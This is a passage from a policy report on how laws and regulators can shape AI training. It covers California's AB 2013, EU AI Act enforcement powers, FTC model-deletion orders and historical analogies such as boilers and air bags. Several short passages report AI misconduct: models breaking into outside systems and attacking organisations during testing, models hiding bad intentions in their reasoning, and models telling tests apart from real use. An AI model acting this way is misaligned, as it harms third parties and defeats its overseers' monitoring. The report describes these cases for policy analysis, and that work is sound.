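xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of December 2025. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation, force it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and leave it guessing about how much detail to give. In March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal accepted that information about datasets could be a trade secret in principle, but found that xAI had not shown what was distinctive about its own data or its cleaning methods. The decision concerned only a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

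The trade-secret objection is strong for details such as the exact mix of sources or the settings of a good filter, because learning them could save a competitor a lot of money. It is weak for the facts that people outside the company most need, which are whether the company used personal data and whether it filtered its data at all. A competitor would gain very little from learning these. Describing a pathogen filter in detail also creates a safety risk, because its list of keywords could help someone find the dangerous texts.

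The state frontier laws let a developer redact trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. In California no official routinely compares the redacted and full versions, so a company can easily redact too much. Illinois's auditors will see both. Giving the details to an auditor and the conclusions to the public seems the best compromise for training data, provided the auditor is competent and independent.

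In free speech cases, US courts generally give states more room to make companies disclose plain facts about a product than to make them express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The frameworks may be more open to a challenge than AB 2013, because whether a capability could pose a catastrophic risk is partly a judgement, while the number of documents in a dataset is a fact. Developers have less reason to object where they choose their own definitions, but their frameworks are then harder to compare.

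### Whether disclosure changes conduct

The best-known test of a disclosure law is the Toxics Release Inventory, which the US Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories above certain thresholds must report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law that created the inventory set no limit on the releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

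Publicity probably caused some of the decline in reported emissions. After the first figures came out, the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries (Konar and Cohen 1997). Managers also saw totals for their own plants that many had never calculated. But Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so some of the decline would have happened without the inventory.

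Some of the reported decline may not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors did not show reductions as large as the factories had reported. In Massachusetts, Bennear (2008) found that reporting thresholds could account for up to 40% of the reported decline. A plant that cut its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could fall below a 10,000-pound threshold and stop reporting. Its recorded releases would then drop to zero, although its solvent use had barely changed.

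Both problems could affect AI disclosure. Developers write their own accounts of their training data, and outsiders have no independent measurements, like those from an air monitor, to check them against. A company planning a training run near the threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also keep it just below that level to avoid the frontier laws, even though its model would be about as capable as one the laws cover.

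Journalists could use the inventory to rank factories by pounds of pollution, and investors could act on the ranking the same day. The AI laws don't allow this kind of comparison because they call for frameworks written in prose. New York could make developers easier to compare by using its power to add reporting requirements. For example, it could ask every large developer what share of a common set of hazardous documents its filter catches. Developers would then have a number to improve, and an auditor could rerun the test.

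## Regulators' powers and enforcement

No article of the EU AI Act requires developers to filter hazardous material out of their training data, but the AI Office could still pressure them to do so. It could publish guidance that describes filtering as normal practice, ask a company what it removed, test the company's model for hazardous knowledge, and demand changes if the model proved dangerous. A company might also promise to filter its data so that the Commission would close a case. Existing law already provides the powers for all of this, but guidance is not binding and the other steps apply to one company at a time. To change the rules for every provider without a new law, the Commission needs a delegated act, which amends or supplements non-essential parts of an existing law.

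### Delegated acts

Under Article 51, the Commission updates the compute threshold by delegated act and can add benchmarks and indicators for identifying the most capable models. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, the model in the earlier example, at 3.6×10²⁵, would no longer count automatically as one of the most advanced. A new benchmark could bring in a model that took less compute to train but scored very well at planning cyberattacks.

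Neither change would specify how developers must train their models. The Commission could come closer by using its power under Article 53 to amend the list of what providers must record in their technical documentation. It could add the error rate of any filter used on the training data. Providers that filter would then have to measure how well their filters work, but a provider without a filter could comply by stating that it has none.

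The Commission has been slow to use even the simpler power, despite the calls for a new compute threshold that Bertuzzi reported.

### The AI Office's powers, in order of severity

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, its powers start in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

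| Power | What has to come first | What it could mean for a filter on pathogen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis and purpose | The company describes the filter and hands over its records |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | Experts test whether the model has the knowledge anyway |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | The company must reduce the risk, possibly by retraining |
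| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A judgement that the step is necessary and appropriate | The company cannot offer the model in the EU |
| Fine (Article 101) | A finding of an intentional or negligent breach | The company pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### Requests for information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

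Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission used its first requests, in August, to ask developers how they keep people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) also reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law. Some had not published the required summary of their training data.

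A request for information does not oblige a company to change its training, but the Commission can fine the company if its reply is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A claim such as "We filter dangerous biology data" is therefore riskier in a formal reply than in a blog post. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission sends another and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

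#### Evaluations

The AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface and to source code, but not to weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, also lists access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using the model. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the company's employees have.

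With the weights, evaluators could fine-tune the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to see whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This prevents the provider from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them, and it lets the AI Office use the same test on several companies. The regulation's list of types of access does not mention training data, so officials who wanted samples would probably have to rely on employee-level access or request them under Article 91.

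#### Mitigations and removal from the market

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures without evaluating the model if they are needed to comply with Article 53, which covers documentation, copyright and the public summary of training data. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. The Commission can therefore get a missing summary corrected much more easily than a missing filter.

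Even after an evaluation, the Commission would find it hard to justify a demand to filter training data. Filtering happens before pre-training, so applying it to a finished model means training the model again, which takes weeks or months. The company would offer a less burdensome measure, such as refusal training or a separate filter on outputs, and EU law requires the Commission to choose that measure if it works equally well. The Commission would have a stronger argument against a developer that publishes its weights, since users can remove these alternative safeguards. But by then copies of the old model may be on thousands of computers, and a recall could not remove them, so for such models a demand is useful only before release.

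In urgent cases, the procedural regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary evidence of a breach. These measures can include keeping the model off the market.

A settlement may be the most likely way for a training technique to become binding on a particular company. During talks with the AI Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the case. A provider that promised to filter pathogen texts from its next model's training data would then have a legal duty that its competitors did not have. If it broke the promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

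#### Fines

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit only for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. According to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds for a fine include breaching the Act, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a requested measure.

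Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and can challenge the fine before the EU courts. These safeguards make a fine a slow response to a dangerous model. Fines matter more for their effect on earlier stages, because a company is more likely to answer questions fully and accept a mitigation if refusal could cost it hundreds of millions.

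### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

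The Commission then took milder steps. It sent both companies requests for information in October and asked for more in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about monitoring could lead towards a training requirement. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in this reasoning could teach it to hide them and misbehave anyway. If the replies show the same problem, the AI Office might come to expect developers not to penalise such reasoning in training, and could put that into guidance on the code of practice.

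*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources gave the opposing view that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

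The exemption makes sense for a laboratory experiment that affects nobody outside. It is much less convincing for a test in which a model attacks other companies, since the harm is the same whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption depends on when the activity takes place and does not mention its consequences, so a court could easily rule for the companies running the tests. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models under test were already available to customers, or if the incidents revealed a weakness in the risk assessment of a released model.

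The interpretation of the exemption matters for training because all pre-training happens before release. Under a broad reading, officials can examine how a company trained a model only once the model is on the market, by reviewing its documentation and running their own tests. They might never examine a model that the company keeps for internal use. A narrower reading would let them ask about a training run while the company could still change the data.

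#### Verifying the replies

In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the capacity to verify companies' compute figures and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter.

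The AI Office already has most of the legal access it would need to check developers' claims. Officials can request the records behind a compute figure, and they could rerun a test on the provider's machines, since the Commission can specify how fast the access must be. The letter mainly concerns having the staff to do this. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, but one adviser cannot rerun the evaluations of every large developer. Until it has a bigger team, the AI Office will have to choose a few claims to check, and claims about dangerous capabilities seem a better use of its time than small differences in compute.

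### Enforcement by American states

State attorneys general have fewer enforcement options short of a lawsuit than the AI Office does. Under the frontier laws, they cannot on their own authority order a company to change its training data or withdraw a model. They have to identify a violation, such as a company breaking a commitment in its published framework, and sue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The best-known allegation is still the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's coding model. The lack of cases could mean that developers are keeping their promises or that the state has no good way to find out when they break them, and no public evidence shows which.

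New York is building a larger organisation before its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The registration office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services and will receive registrations and incident reports. It can also impose some penalties itself. On 17 November 2026 Letitia James, the attorney general, announced a separate unit to bring cases under the act and other AI safety laws. Its incoming head is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, and hiring had begun, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

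Large developers will pay for the oversight through fees, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget. Dividing the work between two agencies could cause problems, because DIGIT will see the reports and can ask for more information, but the lawyers who can sue over a false statement about training are in the other agency. The two agencies will need to share what they learn.

Attorneys general can also act under ordinary consumer law, without an AI statute. In 2024, more than a year before the Texas AI law took effect, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patients' records. The state alleged that Pieces had advertised a misleadingly low error rate, which the company denied. Under the settlement, Pieces must tell customers what type of data or models it used to train its products.

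### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has developed the remedy that affects training most directly, which is requiring companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has imposed this remedy in several settlements. In 2019 it included algorithms in a deletion order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and it later applied the idea to companies whose products used machine learning.

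Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, when for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos and used them to develop face recognition technology. In the 2021 settlement, it paid no fine but agreed to delete the photos from closed accounts and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

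WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-management app for children. According to the FTC, it collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it. The FTC could also obtain a penalty because the case rested on a children's privacy law.

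The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent false matches, and that staff followed or accused innocent customers as a result. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. The FTC objected mainly to how Rite Aid used the system, so deletion orders are not limited to data that a company collected by deceit.

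#### Why deletion reaches training

A company that deletes only a dataset keeps most of what it gained, because training has already stored the useful patterns in the model's weights. If it loses the model too, it loses that gain and has to train a new model on data it may lawfully use if it still wants the product. Even before a rule requires it, other developers should keep records of where each dataset came from, so that a problem with one source does not put the whole model at risk.

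The remedy of destroying a model is much harder to apply to a large language model. Everalbum's models depended heavily on its users' photos. But if 10,000 of the billion documents in a language model's training data were improperly collected, they would make up only 0.001% of the data, and destroying a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would seem out of proportion. The FTC might accept a promise to leave the documents out of the next version, but the company would keep the benefit of using them until then. An order that covers models developed "in part" with the data also leaves unclear whether it covers a smaller model trained on the first one's answers.

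The FTC's checks on deletion are also weak, because it relies largely on a company's sworn statement that it has deleted the model. Lying in such a statement is a crime, but the weights are easy to copy and keep.

No court has tested how far this power extends, because the three companies settled. The FTC's willingness to use it also changes with its leadership. In December 2025, the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, citing the administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI.

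The FTC would need to show an unfair or deceptive practice before it could order a developer to delete a model whose training data included instructions for growing a pathogen. If the developer had told customers that it filtered out such material but had not, the claim would be deceptive, and deleting the model or retraining it on filtered data would be a fitting remedy.

### Who does the checking

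All the powers described so far depend on someone who can judge whether a filter works well. Regulators' staff have legal authority and no commercial interest in the result, but regulators compete with AI companies for the same specialists and usually pay less.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts, either directly from its scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the choice. Past work for a provider does not automatically exclude an expert. This is probably unavoidable because so few people know how to evaluate the largest models, but it could lead to disputes about independence.

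In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Public institutes are another source of expertise. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study, tests companies' models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST does similar work. Both rely mainly on voluntary agreements, so even an institute with more technical skill than a regulator can lose access if a company stops cooperating. In the EU, combining an institute's staff with the AI Office's right of access would solve both the regulator's lack of expertise and the institute's dependence on voluntary access.

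#### California's proposal for auditors inside companies

On 7 December 2026 California legislators proposed a much stronger system in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would have the state assign independent evaluators to large frontier developers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes them as auditors stationed inside the companies. Developers would also have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally, so the bill would avoid the EU's dispute about testing.

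An auditor who is present during training can examine things that later disappear or become hard to change. If a developer uses a filter to remove pathogen data, for example, the auditor could sample the data before the run starts and check whether the code covers every source. If it missed one, the developer could fix the problem in a day. An annual audit might find the same gap only after months of training. If the state assigns the auditor, the developer also can't choose a lenient one.

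Auditors who spend years with a company's engineers may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site, and California could do the same. Auditors would also know trade secrets that competitors would pay for, so the state would need strict rules on which jobs they could take next. Those rules would make it harder to recruit auditors from an already small pool.

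Under AB 1, California's Office of Emergency Services could act on the evaluators' findings by issuing emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing resources a company devotes to frontier research and development, and set a minimum share for reducing risks. Companies would have to report monthly how they divide their computing resources, and an independent party would verify the figures.

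These bills would delegate far more power than SB 53 does. A limit on research compute is itself a training requirement, and an official could set it without another vote of the legislature. The main argument for this is speed, since a bill can take most of a year to pass. The danger is that an emergency office with little experience of AI would decide how fast an industry may develop. In December 2026, both bills were at the very start of the legislative process.

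### One federal rule or several state ones

Congress could override much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December 2026, and the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

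The draft would probably affect training requirements more than any other part of state AI law, because training is central to developing a model. It seems to cover all three frontier laws, as well as AB 1 and SB 27. Texas could probably still bring a case like the one against Pieces, because a general ban on deceptive advertising does not specifically regulate model development.

If the act became law in July 2027, its preemption would run until July 2030. Illinois's audit duty, due to start in January 2028, would be blocked for its first two and a half years if the courts treated it as a rule on model development. That would leave the United States without its only mandatory outside audit of frontier developers, unless the federal framework included one.

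#### Arguments for a single rule

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California suspends the model's training, customers in Ohio lose the model too, although they cannot vote for California's legislators. Separate state rules can also conflict. Today the conflicts are mostly minor, such as different deadlines for reporting an incident. A company can satisfy every state by meeting the shortest deadline, but it could not comply with both states if one ordered it to delete data that the other required it to keep.

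The federal government also knows more than the states about some of the hazards. Its laboratories and intelligence agencies hold classified information on biological and nuclear weapons that a state auditor would not normally see, so a federal agency is better placed to decide which documents a filter should catch.

#### Arguments against preemption

States have passed the only US laws that require frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Preempting these laws before a federal replacement is working could leave the US with no enforceable rule for several years. An agency might need a year or two to hire staff and write regulations, which would use up much of the three-year period.

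Current state laws look fairly consistent with one another. New York and Illinois largely followed California's SB 53, which allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rule is at least as strict. States can also build on each other's laws, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

A state's rule is not unlawful just because it affects people elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. A training requirement similarly regulates how a company makes a product sold in the state.

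Earlier attempts to preempt state AI laws failed or had limited effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. Preemption limited to three years is easier to defend than a ten-year moratorium because Congress would have to look at the results before extending it.

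States' powers depend largely on whether federal law sets minimum requirements, which states may exceed, or maximum ones. For disclosure and audits, a minimum seems better, because extra reports are a small burden for a large developer and a stricter state may find a check that works. The case for a single national decision-maker is strongest for orders to suspend training or limit compute, because one state's mistake would affect every user. Congress could reserve those powers for a federal agency and leave the rest to the states, but it would first have to create an agency able to use them.

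## How earlier technical requirements entered regulation

The oldest binding rules on AI training are only a few years old, too recent to show how such rules develop, so this section draws on five American cases involving older technologies. Lawmakers and agencies set technical requirements for steam boilers, car exhaust, air bags and defence contractors' computers, and a federal standard once included a faulty method for generating random numbers. People remember these cases because of a disaster or a long fight, so they probably overstate how long a routine requirement takes to become binding.

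### Steam boilers

In March 1905 the operators of the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down their newer boiler because it needed maintenance after a hard winter, according to the New England Historical Society. The older boiler they used instead exploded, and the four-storey factory collapsed and caught fire. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts 58 deaths and 117 injuries, while other accounts give about 150 injuries.

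Engineers had known for half a century how to make boiler explosions less likely. From 1852, federal inspectors tested the boilers of passenger steamboats by filling them with water at one and a half times their working pressure. Water barely expands when it escapes, so a weak boiler leaks during the test instead of exploding. But the federal law did not cover factories, and most states left factory boilers to their owners and to insurance companies, which inspected the boilers they insured.

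Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906, and the next year the state introduced rules written by a five-person Board of Boiler Rules. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes the rules as a brief document that limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and gave guidelines for plugs and rivets.

Other states began to write their own rules, so a manufacturer might have to build different boilers for different states. In 1911 ASME's president, Edward Meier, proposed a single code. Meier also ran a boiler company, and John Stevens, who chaired the committee that drafted the code, had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME describes the people who maintained the code as volunteers from manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups. Some manufacturers objected to the first draft, and the committee revised it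 after public hearings. The 1914 edition appeared in 1915 and had 114 small pages.

With the code, an inspector could calculate a boiler's highest permitted pressure from measurements of the boiler itself:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

P is the pressure limit, TS is the strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, and E is the strength of the riveted joint as a share of the plate's. R is the boiler's inside radius, and FS is a safety factor, which was 5 for new boilers. For a new boiler with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a joint 80% as strong as the plate, the limit is 22,000 ÷ 150, or about 147 pounds per square inch.

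ASME could not make anyone follow the code. States wrote it into law one at a time over several decades, and manufacturers helped lobby for it because they preferred one set of rules. Today it has legal force in nearly every state. Inspectors from the state or an insurer check a boiler during manufacture and again once it is in use. Explosions became rare even though working pressures rose. Better steel and the change from riveting to welding were part of the reason.

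Investigators attributed the Brockton boiler explosion to a crack that inspectors could not see because it was hidden where two plates overlapped. The 1914 code therefore banned overlapping joints along the length of larger boilers and required the plates to meet edge to edge under covering straps. Similarly, if tests of a finished AI model cannot reliably find hazardous knowledge, a rule-maker may do better to prescribe data filtering that keeps it out.

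An inspector can see which kind of joint a boiler has, but cannot see from a model's weights which documents its developer removed from the training data. The boiler code also used a formula for when steel breaks, and there is no comparable formula for how many hazardous documents a model can be trained on before it becomes dangerous.

### Car exhaust

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by a unanimous vote in the Senate and 374 to 1 in the House, according to *Was the Environmental Protection Agency run by ‘zealots’ in the early-70s?* (2024), an article on the car-history site Indie Auto. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the act limited cars from the 1975 model year to 10% of the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) that the rules allowed for 1970 models, and cars from the 1976 model year to 10% of the nitrogen oxides that 1971 models actually emitted.

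Legislators based the 90% cuts on estimates of what clean air would require. No carmaker had a system that could achieve them reliably for the life of a car. The act set limits on emissions without naming a device to meet them, but most engineers expected to use a catalytic converter, whose metal coating helps turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones.

#### The delays

The act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, refused in 1972. A federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, and Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in 1973 after public hearings. Weaker interim limits applied to 1975 cars, with stricter ones in California.

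Carmakers thought even the interim limits were too strict. Time reported that General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II promised to look for administrative, legislative and legal ways to soften them. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes testimony from a year earlier, in which a General Motors vice president told Congress that fitting converters to all 1975 models could conceivably cause a "complete stoppage" of production.

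General Motors then put catalytic converters on its 1975 cars, as did most other carmakers in the US market, and production did not stop. The industry could do in 1975 much of what it had called close to impossible in 1972. This doesn't prove that the original deadline was achievable, because General Motors had warned about a faster timetable than the one it eventually faced.

The full cuts took much longer. The first three columns below list the original limits and deadlines from *Milestones*, an archived timeline of vehicle pollution rules. Congress postponed the deadlines again in 1974 and 1977.

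| Pollutant | Limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Model year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some waivers |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

#### What made the converter possible

Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, had invented a catalytic converter for cars by the 1950s, but it was of little use because the lead in petrol coated the catalyst and stopped it working. To protect converters from lead, the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. Carmakers could not have used converters to meet the emission limits if the government had regulated only cars and not petrol.

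Congress had also barred states from setting their own exhaust limits, except for California, which had started earlier. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that converters would have developed more slowly if the state had not been willing to push carmakers. California's stricter interim limits let companies introduce converters in one large market first. Congress could similarly let one state go further than the federal rule on AI, so that developers would face two sets of requirements instead of fifty. This approach would work less well for training, because a carmaker can build a separate version for California much more cheaply than a developer can train a separate model.

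The EPA says its emissions standards "directly sparked" the catalytic converter and other technologies. The agency has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim. Carmakers had known about converters for years but fitted them widely only when the law required cleaner exhaust.

#### Measuring the exhaust

To certify a car, the EPA runs it on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds and weighs the pollutants in the exhaust. The test doesn't depend on how the carmaker achieved the result, and the grams per mile measure what the public breathes. AI rules have no equivalent unit. A model's score on multiple-choice biology questions is only a rough guide to whether it could help someone make a weapon, so requiring a 90% lower score would not reduce the danger by a known amount.

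A good measurement can fail if the product can detect the test. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model can learn to do this without anyone programming it to. Regulators would therefore need to check models in ordinary use as well, which is much harder than measuring exhaust because of privacy and the variety of users' questions.

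### Air bags

Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting people in crashes, began in 1968 as a requirement to fit seat belts, according to *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (Kratzke, 1995). Few people wore the belts. In July 1969 the federal safety agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave notice that it planned to require protection that worked without action by the occupant. In 1971 it issued a rule that carmakers could meet with air bags or self-fastening belts.

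#### Fifteen years of reversals

Carmakers sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court held that NHTSA could require technology that was not yet in wide use. But the court blocked the rule because NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Two laboratories could have crashed identical cars and got different results because one dummy had a stiffer neck. NHTSA had to define a better dummy before it could enforce the requirement. Article 15 of the EU AI Act similarly requires robustness without specifying a test.

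A 1973 NHTSA revision let carmakers fit a device that stopped the car from starting until the front occupants fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring it. The public anger also made officials more cautious about air bags. In a 1976 statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Transportation Secretary William Coleman listed doubts about air bags' effectiveness and cost, suspected hazards, and objections about freedom of choice. He chose a demonstration programme instead of a mandate.

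The next administration reversed that decision in 1977 and required automatic protection starting with the 1982 models. NHTSA cancelled the requirement in October 1981, under President Reagan. It argued that most carmakers would comply with automatic belts that drivers could detach.

Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, challenged the cancellation. On appeal in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1982), safety groups and the American Academy of Pediatrics supported them, while the carmakers' association intervened on the other side. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1983 that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. It held that if detachable belts would not work, NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone, and that the agency had given no reason for not doing so.

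The court required the agency to reconsider and explain its decision, but did not order anyone to install an air bag. The ruling still shows why a formal regulation lasts longer than a purchasing policy. A new administration can usually withdraw a purchasing memorandum without explaining the decision to a court.

#### The 1984 compromise and the government's order

In September 1983 the Transportation Department suspended the requirement for a year to consider the ruling (Federal Register, 1984). In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection, starting with 10% of 1987 models and reaching all 1990 models. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989.

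The condition gave carmakers a reason to campaign for seat belt laws, which saved lives and cost the companies little. Only 13% of people wore seat belts at the time, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Many states passed such laws, but too few met the federal criteria, so the requirement stayed.

The federal government bought more than 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver-side air bags. The insurers Travelers and Aetna together ordered about 2,000 similar cars. General Motors had sold air-bag cars in the 1970s and stopped because few customers wanted them, so a guaranteed order gave Ford a reason to begin production. The cars also provided evidence from real crashes.

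The government's order covered less than 0.1% of the cars Americans bought in a year and imposed no duty on other carmakers. The order made the later mandate easier to defend because opponents could no longer argue that the device was untried. A government could do the same for data filtering by ordering one model with a well-documented filter and publishing the test results. Unlike GSA's AI clause, which sets terms for a whole class of purchases, such an order would have little effect on companies that did not want it.

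By the end of the 1980s, several carmakers were advertising air bags. Congress made air bags themselves compulsory in 1991, and all new cars and light trucks had to have them by 1998, almost three decades after the first notice.

#### A test that protected some people better than others

Automotive Fleet reports an estimate that air bags saved 15,000 lives over 20 years, and attributes 242 deaths to them. Many of the dead were children or small women. The worst year was 1997, when air bags killed 53 people, 31 of them children.

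NHTSA's crash test was partly responsible for airbags that could kill a small person sitting close to them. The test required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles per hour, so carmakers designed airbags that inflated with great force. In 2000 NHTSA added tests with smaller dummies, including child-sized ones, and manufacturers introduced airbags that inflate more gently or not at all when the occupant is too small. A developer that trained a model to pass one fixed safety test could create a similar problem for users the test did not represent.

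Air bags are much easier to regulate than training data. An inspector can open the steering wheel and find the bag, a laboratory can repeat the crash, and police reports show who died. When NHTSA chose the wrong test, the deaths revealed the mistake. Data filtering is meant to prevent rare catastrophes, so a regulator that chose a poor test for a filter might not discover the mistake until a disaster happened.

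### Defence contractors' computer security

US defence contractors often hold sensitive information that isn't classified, such as drawings of aircraft parts. In 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for protecting this information. The version that contractors currently follow has 110 requirements, including two-factor authentication and staff training. A contract clause made the document binding from the end of 2017, and the clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the information.

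#### Self-attestation and what the audits found

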